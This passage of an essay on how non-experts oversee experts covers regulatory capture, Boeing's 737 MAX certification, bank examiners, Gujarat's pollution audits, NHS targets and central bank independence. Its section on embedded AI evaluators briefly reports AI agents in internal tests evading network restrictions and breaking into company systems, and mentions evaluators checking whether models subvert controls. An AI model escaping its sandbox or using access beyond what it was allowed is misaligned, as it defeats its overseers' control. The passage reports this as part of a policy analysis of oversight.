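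It is harder to show that the airlines caused this. They benefited from the limits on competition, and most opposed deregulation in the 1970s, so they had a motive. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that agencies had generally been heavily influenced by the people they regulate. But that was a critic's opinion of agencies in general, and it doesn't show that lobbying led the Board to turn down any particular airline. Board members may have sincerely believed that more competition would bankrupt the industry. The Board also began to allow more competition before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, even though many airlines still wanted protection. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the U.S. case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but they still consider proof of intent elusive.

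The diagnosis matters because people who find capture often recommend abolishing the regulation. Carpenter and Moss reserve that remedy, or a complete replacement of the agency, for "strong" capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation. In "weak" capture, which they expect to be much more common, the industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. Industries can also capture an agency to loosen its rules, which they call "corrosive" capture. Abolishing the rules would then give the industry what it wanted.

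Their standard is good for deciding whom to blame, but it will miss much of what Hakenes and Schnabel describe. Regulators are unlikely to write down that they approved something they did not understand. A bank's staff may also believe their own faulty model. They then have no intent to mislead, so this definition does not count the case as capture, even though the regulator makes the same bad decision. To check whether a regulator forms its own judgement, an overseer could ask the regulator's staff to explain the bank's argument, and the best objection to it, without the bank's help.

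## Can overseers rely on inspectors who are close to the inspected?

To explain a bank's argument without the bank's help, a regulator needs staff who understand it. Such experts are scarce and expensive, and their knowledge goes out of date once they stop practicing. Overseers therefore rely on people close to the firm. Aviation regulators may let a manufacturer's own engineers certify parts of an aircraft. Environmental regulators may require factories to hire outside auditors, and bank supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks.

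A manufacturer's engineers know the design best, but the manufacturer decides their pay and promotion. Outside auditors can compare many firms, but they depend on those firms to rehire them. Resident bank examiners work for the government, so the bank can't dismiss them. Spending years among the bank's staff teaches them how it works, but may also lead them to see its problems as its managers do.

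### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and US law lets it delegate the work. When it certified the 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them, according to a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

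The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. It originally acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version could act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

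The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing it, and the FAA had delegated the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died.

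An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The FAA's engineers would probably have understood the danger of relying on one sensor if they had studied the final design. But because the FAA had delegated work to Boeing, they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to study it.

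According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating when it shouldn't, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that these employees had told the FAA about the test. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents with delegated authority perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

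Missing information does not explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying between the crashes. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It had already issued new instructions to pilots, and it allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on the software.

In 2019 the FAA took over the final safety sign-off of each new MAX. The next year Congress required the agency to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. Boeing still paid the employees who acted for the FAA at the company. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against them, but could still punish them through salaries and layoffs.

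A month before that report, a panel blew off a new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training and supervision, and found that FAA inspections and audits had failed to deal with repeated faults in Boeing's production. The FAA capped production and sent more inspectors. By September 2025 it was confident enough to let Boeing sign off some new aircraft again, with the two alternating weeks. It has also renewed Boeing's delegated authority until 2028.

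### Examiners inside the bank

Resident examiners work for government agencies, not the bank they inspect. US law gives them access to the bank's records, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. They can still miss a great deal. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when the bank's traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had not properly told the examiners about the trades, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on reports showing that the traders had broken the bank's own risk limits.

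Examiners may not want to antagonise people they see every day. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, investigated how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks and found that its staff were too deferential. One employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The Comptroller's office moves the head of each large bank's examination team to another bank after about five years, but the successor then has to learn a complicated bank from scratch.

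At Silicon Valley Bank the examiners did identify serious problems. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they took out more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

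The Federal Reserve's own review, published seven weeks later, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners criticised the bank's planning for sudden withdrawals but still rated its ability to meet them as satisfactory. In August 2022 they downgraded its management and began preparing a formal agreement requiring improvements. They had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

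The examiners understood the danger from interest rates less well. They noted weaknesses in three successive annual reviews but issued no formal warning. In April 2022 the bank found it had exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk, so it changed its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the reported risk, though the bank still held the same bonds. Examiners planned to downgrade the bank over its interest-rate risk, but it failed before they had done so.

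The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michael Barr, who led the review, was the Fed official in charge of supervision when the bank failed, and the review partly blamed policies that predated him. But the GAO also found that supervisors had been slow to move from warnings to stronger action.

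More technical training might have helped the examiners see the interest-rate problem sooner, but it would have done little to shorten the months they spent on a formal agreement after judging the management deficient. In late 2025 the Fed told its examiners to focus on serious financial risks rather than procedures and paperwork. That might speed up cases like this one, although the Fed also planned to cut its central supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

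### Auditors whom the factory pays

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the licence of any firm that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

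Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
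- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

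The researchers also had the engineers repeat readings at plants that had kept the old system, to find out how honest ordinary auditors were. The engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85%. So 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, which implies they hid roughly two-thirds of the readings that broke the limit. They tended to choose numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne dust, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

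The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some cheating continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

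Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Better audits would probably have achieved much less under a regulator that never punished anyone.

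The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Pay for accuracy began a year later than the rest, but it began for all the auditors in the new system at once, and by then they had also had a year's experience of repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it helped, though not from a randomised comparison. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. For instance, if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor who received a flat fee. A government that adopted only the cheapest change should therefore not expect an 80% improvement.

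The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, so the reform only had to give them a reason to do it honestly. Their readings were also fairly easy to check, because another team could repeat them at the same chimney. Overseers would find it much harder to check a judgement about how quickly pilots will respond to a fault they have never seen.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested AI models just before their release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses risks that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes one such incident at OpenAI in 2026. AI agents in internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems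 and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic began doing this the next month with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see this information and report their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts who own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially.

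Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks. It cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Two METR reports published in November showed how this worked in practice. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with its host in public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its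 main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe much of the missing evidence in general terms. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the rest, much as a legislator has to trust a staff economist.

OpenAI followed with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms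 the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment for the six-week pilot, that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the four agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic. But they give assessors more freedom than they had a year earlier, when OpenAI stated in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications.

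The table sets two of the new arrangements beside the banking model.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | The company's commitment | A six-week agreement |
| What they can see | The bank's records | Much of what employees see | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Examination reports are normally secret | Publishes its own reports | Publishes its own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
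| Redaction | The bank has no say, because the agency controls disclosure | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through their agency | None | None |

The AI evaluators can tell the public much more than bank examiners can. The public learned the details of Silicon Valley Bank's examinations only because the Fed released them after the bank failed. Publicity is also the evaluators' main source of influence because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. But Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may have more influence than the public does.

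In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR later published its disagreement with Anthropic, which counts somewhat against the charge. But that disagreement concerned a warning threshold, and METR still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. A finding that prevented the company from launching a product would be a harder test.

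Boeing's case suggests that the evaluators' broad access is valuable, because the FAA's engineers could not question a design change they had not heard about. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had both access and legal powers but still acted too late, so a law giving METR the power to stop a project would not guarantee that METR used that power in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding law.

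The AI arrangements have only some of the protections of the reformed audits in Gujarat. Transluce has removed one conflict of interest by refusing payment. But OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different assignment, so none of them routinely repeats another's measurements.

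## Can overseers judge results when they cannot follow the reasoning?

In Gujarat, the researchers could check an auditor by having someone else measure the same chimney. Overseers who cannot repeat an expert's work may still be able to see how it turned out, as patients often can. Outcome-based oversight means judging officials by results without assessing how they reached their decisions. It works well only under certain conditions:

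- The overseer can measure the result.
- The result arrives soon enough for the overseer to act on it.
- The result depends mostly on what the official did.
- The official makes enough similar decisions for luck to average out.
- The official cannot easily improve the measurement without improving the result.

A cataract surgeon, who does many similar operations and soon sees the results, nearly meets all five conditions. An engineer who designs a store for nuclear waste meets almost none, because the store might not leak for a thousand years. Most officials are somewhere in between, and a central bank with an inflation target meets more of the conditions than most officials do.

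### Which agencies have visible results?

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see their staff's work, which he called "outputs", and whether they can see its results, which he called "outcomes". A police officer's outputs include patrols and arrests, while the outcome is how safe the neighbourhood becomes.

| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Examples |
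|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Collecting taxes, paying pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Inspecting workplaces, running an army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | Managing forests, fighting a war |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols, diplomacy, teaching |

Judging by results is most valuable in craft agencies, where managers can see the results but not the work. They cannot watch a forest ranger all day, but they can find out whether the forest is healthy. In a procedural agency, managers can count safety inspections but can hardly tell whether the inspections prevented a lung disease that takes twenty years to develop, so they tend to check whether inspectors followed the rules. In coping agencies, managers can see neither the work nor its results, and often must rely on complaints.

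In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) returned to agencies whose goals nobody can turn into a clear test. He suggested looking at how private schools, colleges and hospitals handle the same problem. One difference is that a bad private school may lose its pupils, whereas a neighbourhood can't easily switch police forces.

Overseers cannot always judge experts by their results, even when those results are visible. An army at war fights few major battles, and the enemy's mistakes may decide them. Results can also come too late. Overseers learned how accurate the American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons was only after the invasion.

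### What a clean record proves

Results are least informative about rare disasters, which are often what overseers most want to prevent. Suppose an official decides once a month whether a new drug is safe to sell, and none of her 120 decisions over ten years has led to a disaster. If each decision carries the same independent risk p, the chance of no disasters in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

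If an official makes 120 decisions over ten years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk of disaster per decision is about 2.5%. If the true risk were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. But an official with a 2.5% risk would cause a disaster about every three years, and ten clean years are only just enough to rule out someone that dangerous.

| Risk per decision that the overseer wants to rule out | Clean decisions needed | Years at one decision a month |
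|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 120 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

A clean record is also weak evidence for choosing between officials. Suppose half of them are careful, with a risk of 0.5% per decision, and half are careless, with a risk of 1%. A careful official has a 55% chance of a clean decade, and a careless one 30%. After ten clean years, the probability that an official is careless falls only from 50% to 35%.

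The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, which is often untrue. If a bank supervisor approves 120 loan portfolios that are all safe only while house prices rise, they may all fail in the same year. Until then, rising prices will give the supervisor a perfect record even if their judgment is poor.

Overseers can learn faster by counting near misses, which are more common than disasters. But they usually depend on insiders to report these events, as the FAA did with Boeing's simulator test.

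### Good decisions with bad luck

When something does go wrong, overseers may infer too much from it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

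The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had made the same decision at the same odds. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the successful decision higher in 44% and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. They rated the rest equally, and many recalled that they were repeating an earlier answer.

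Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided that problem by showing each participant only one version of the bypass case. The 692 participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 who thought outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found outcome bias among 2,058 Americans, and again when they repeated the question about a month later.

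The people in these experiments knew everything the physician knew, so learning the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Overseers usually know less than the official. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is then fair evidence of a bad decision, since the official may have ignored a warning that the overseer never saw. An overseer without expertise therefore has good reason to look at results, but cannot easily judge how much of a result was luck. The participants were students and members of the public, so the experiments don't establish how strong the bias is among legislators or judges.

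Luck can greatly affect a surgeon's death rate. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, note that when only about 2% of patients die, one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year. If equally skilled surgeons each performed 100 operations with that risk, about 13% of them would have no deaths and 14% would have four or more. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Overseers could reduce this problem by holding officials to account for how they made their decisions, but they would need some way to assess that process.

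### Rewarding what the overseer can measure

Officials may also neglect whatever the overseer does not measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A teacher, for example, can spend her time on exam practice, which raises test scores, or on teaching pupils to think for themselves, which the school cannot measure. If her tiredness depends only on her total hours, she will do both only when an hour of each earns her the same bonus.

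Since the school cannot measure the second kind of work, b is zero. In this simple version, any bonus for test scores, however small, leads her to spend all her time on exam practice. If she would work reasonable hours for a fixed salary, the school may do better to offer no bonus. It could also divide the job, paying bonuses to staff who do only measurable work and fixed salaries to the others.

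Most teachers care about their pupils, so a real bonus would probably shift only some of their time towards what it rewards. Adding measures would not necessarily solve the problem because, as Bevan and Hood summarise the argument, relying on a few good measures causes serious distortion, and so does relying on many poor ones.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) had faced long waits for decades when the government introduced much tougher targets in 2000. Officials published each hospital's performance, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it, so researchers could compare England with them.

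Reported waits in England fell. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent over four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them.

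Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared changes in waiting times in England with those in Scotland. They estimated that the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. The median wait hardly changed, and the shortest waits became about a day longer.

Propper and colleagues found little sign that hospitals had neglected other work, although Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests they would have. English hospitals admitted 11% more planned patients than they otherwise would have, with no apparent effect on emergency admissions or on how long planned patients stayed. The researchers also did not find that death rates had risen. Staff may have worked harder instead of just shifting effort from other work, possibly because almost everyone agreed that waits were too long.

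Some managers did cheat, or met a target in a way that defeated its purpose. Bevan and Hood collected many examples:

- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% before the new system, and afterwards even the worst reported nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" some times to below eight minutes.
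- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 NHS organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. The government never checked the figures systematically, so nobody knows how common cheating was. If reported figures meet a target, the overseer cannot tell from them whether the service improved, unmeasured work suffered, staff met the target in a way that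 defeated its purpose, or somebody changed the data.

These examples do not cancel out the findings of Propper and colleagues, who also found that hospitals had taken some patients off the waiting lists, temporarily or for good. They measured waits from the decision to admit a patient until the admission, and suspending a patient from the list would not have shortened that. The long waits probably did become shorter. However, death rates and lengths of stay would not show that patients had gone blind after missing an eye appointment. The targets achieved what the government most wanted, but they also harmed some patients in ways its own measures could not detect.

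Waits in England later grew again. The NHS now aims to treat 92% of patients within 18 weeks of referral, but has not met that target for about a decade. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*, reports that only about 65% of waits are under 18 weeks. She also cites an analysis by the Health Foundation, a think tank, which expects the NHS to miss the target again in 2029 and points to a rise in referrals, mostly from family doctors. Hospital managers do not control how many patients family doctors refer, so a missed target may be a poor measure of how well they run their hospitals. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) blames the government's competing demands on the service, and says the service is unlikely to meet any of its goals.

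### Job training in the United States

American job-training agencies could improve their figures by choosing when to report. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, they earned bonuses based partly on how many trainees had a job on the day they officially left the programme. An agency could keep someone enrolled for up to 90 days after the training ended, so it could release trainees who had found jobs and keep the others enrolled in case they found one. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies manipulated these leaving dates, and concluded that this made the training itself less effective.

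Even honest figures would have been a poor guide to how well the training worked. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith compared the official measures with a randomised experiment on the same programme. They found that trainees' jobs and wages soon after leaving were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to how much the training had raised their later earnings. An agency could score well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. To judge the agency fairly, an overseer needs an estimate of how its trainees would have done without the training, and making that estimate takes expertise.

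### Should overseers see decisions as well as results?

Results are an uncertain guide, but watching experts' decisions as well can backfire when the experts care about their reputations, as Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*.

In his example, applied to a public pension fund, a manager chooses each year between shares and bonds, and each is the better choice half the time. Half of all managers are talented, but neither she nor the trustees know whether she is one of them. A talented manager always recognises a year in which shares will do better, but in other years her analysis is no better than a coin toss. An untalented manager's analysis is no better than a coin toss in any year.

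If the trustees see only whether the fund did well, the manager's best way to appear talented is to follow her analysis. She then chooses correctly five times in eight on average. The table gives the probability the trustees would assign to her being talented if they also saw what she bought and expected her to have followed her analysis.

| | Shares did better | Bonds did better |
|---|---|---|
| She bought shares | 2/3 | 1/2 |
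| She bought bonds | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying shares never makes the manager look worse than buying bonds, and sometimes makes her look better, so she will buy shares even when her analysis favours bonds. She is then right only half the time, and because every manager does the same, the trustees learn nothing about her talent.

The problem arises because only one of the choices is evidence of talent. If a talented manager could also recognise at least three-quarters of the good years for bonds, she would follow her analysis even with the trustees watching, and seeing her purchases would help them judge her.

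In Prat's model, only the fear of a visible failure keeps experts from conforming. The more likely an overseer is to see the results, the more safely it can also look at the decisions. This supports releasing information about a decision only once people can begin to judge its effects. Prat also points to evidence that American pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategy, performed worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. That fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

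The managers in the model never steal or take bribes. A real overseer who promises not to look at a manager's decisions gives up a chance to catch theft and bribery. The promise is also hard to keep, because once the manager has chosen, the overseer will always want to know what she bought.

Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that letting overseers see results can also do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse in a coming storm. Closing it would be sensible, but nine times out of ten the bridge will survive and she will seem to have closed it for nothing. An engineer who mainly wants to be proved right will leave it open.

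## What does central bank independence show?

A central banker's results are in the news every month, whereas an engineer who closes a bridge may never learn whether she was right. Most rich countries have given their central bank a goal of low inflation, usually about 2% a year, and let it set interest rates as it thinks best. Politicians cannot overrule its decisions and can dismiss its leaders only in narrow circumstances. They give up more control over the central bank than over almost any other agency, and in exchange they get a result that a layperson can check.

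The elected government usually keeps some say over the goal. In Britain the chancellor (the finance minister) sets the inflation target, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

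### Why politicians tie their own hands

Legislatures usually delegate because officials know more than they do, but the best-known argument for independent central banks does not depend on this difference in knowledge. Building on work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, Barro and Gordon (1981) show in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* that inflation ends up too high even when the policymaker understands the economy and wants what the public wants.

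Their model uses unemployment, but a common version uses output, the amount the economy produces. The policymaker wants to minimise the loss

π² + λ(y − y* − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is output and y* is its normal level. The policymaker would like output to be k above normal, because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society. The weight λ is how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected, πᵉ, when they agreed their wages:

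y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Once wages are fixed, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given and chooses the inflation rate that minimises the loss, which requires

π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But workers and firms can work this out, so they expect the inflation that the policymaker will choose. Setting πᵉ = π gives π = λak, and output stays at its normal level. This unnecessary inflation is called the inflation bias. If λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, the bias is 2 percentage points.

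| Inflation people expect | Inflation the policymaker chooses | Output compared with normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.33 | +1.33 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 18 |

Everyone would be better off with no inflation (a loss of 8) than with 2% inflation (a loss of 12). But if people believed a promise of zero inflation, the policymaker could reduce the loss to 5.33 by breaking it, so people don't believe it. Once they expect 2%, keeping the promise would cause a recession.

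A policymaker who cares about the future may resist the temptation in order to keep a good reputation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) found that concern for reputation is only partly effective, and is less effective when the policymaker discounts the future more heavily. A president facing an election next year is probably less patient than a Fed governor with a 14-year term.

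Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice-chair in the mid-1990s, objected that he had never seen central bankers try to push output above normal. If he is right, k is zero and the bias disappears. The model may describe politicians better. Richard Nixon, for instance, pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election.

### A stricter banker or a penalty

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, inflation falls from 2% to 0.4%. This is another exception to the ally principle, because the overseer gains by choosing an expert whose preferences differ from its own.

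The drawback is that a strict banker does little to offset unexpected shocks to the economy. Suppose a shock cuts output by 3 points after people have agreed their wages. The banker could offset part of the fall by allowing more inflation, but a strict one will allow very little more.

| Banker | Usual inflation | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's preferences (λ = 0.5) | 2 | 3 | −2 |
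| Stricter than the public (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.67 | −2.73 |
| Shares the public's preferences but pays a penalty for inflation | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. With these numbers, the public does better with the strict banker unless the typical shock exceeds about 6.6% of output, which would be enormous.

The last row of the table shows the remedy from *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995). The government ties the banker's rewards to inflation, here by adding 4 to the banker's loss for every point of inflation. This cancels the temptation to create inflation without changing how the banker responds to shocks. It works even if the banker knows things the government doesn't, because the government only has to observe inflation.

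But the government must know what the banker wants. Walsh notes in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that if the banker does not share society's preferences, the best contract is no longer a simple function of inflation. Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that the right inflation target can achieve the same result as Walsh's contract. The target has to be lower than the inflation the public wants, by the amount of the bias. In the example, a government that wanted zero inflation would tell the banker to aim for −2%.

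The economist Bennett McCallum objected that a contract only moves the problem to the government, which has to enforce it. Once people have agreed their wages, a government that wants more output would rather waive the penalty. Walsh thought New Zealand's system was the closest to such a contract. A 1989 law there allowed the government to dismiss the governor for missing an agreed target. Inflation rose above the target's ceiling in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

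### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but similar growth and unemployment. Independence therefore seemed to have benefits without drawbacks, though Rogoff's model predicts that central bankers who are strict about inflation will make employment less stable.

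The comparison cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. Germany had both, but it also had voters who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and would probably have punished any government that let prices rise rapidly. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that the financial industry, which dislikes inflation, lobbies for both independent central banks and the policies that keep inflation low. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that such studies may have found only the "proximate reason" for low inflation. It also questions how researchers turn legal rules into scores and why they mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

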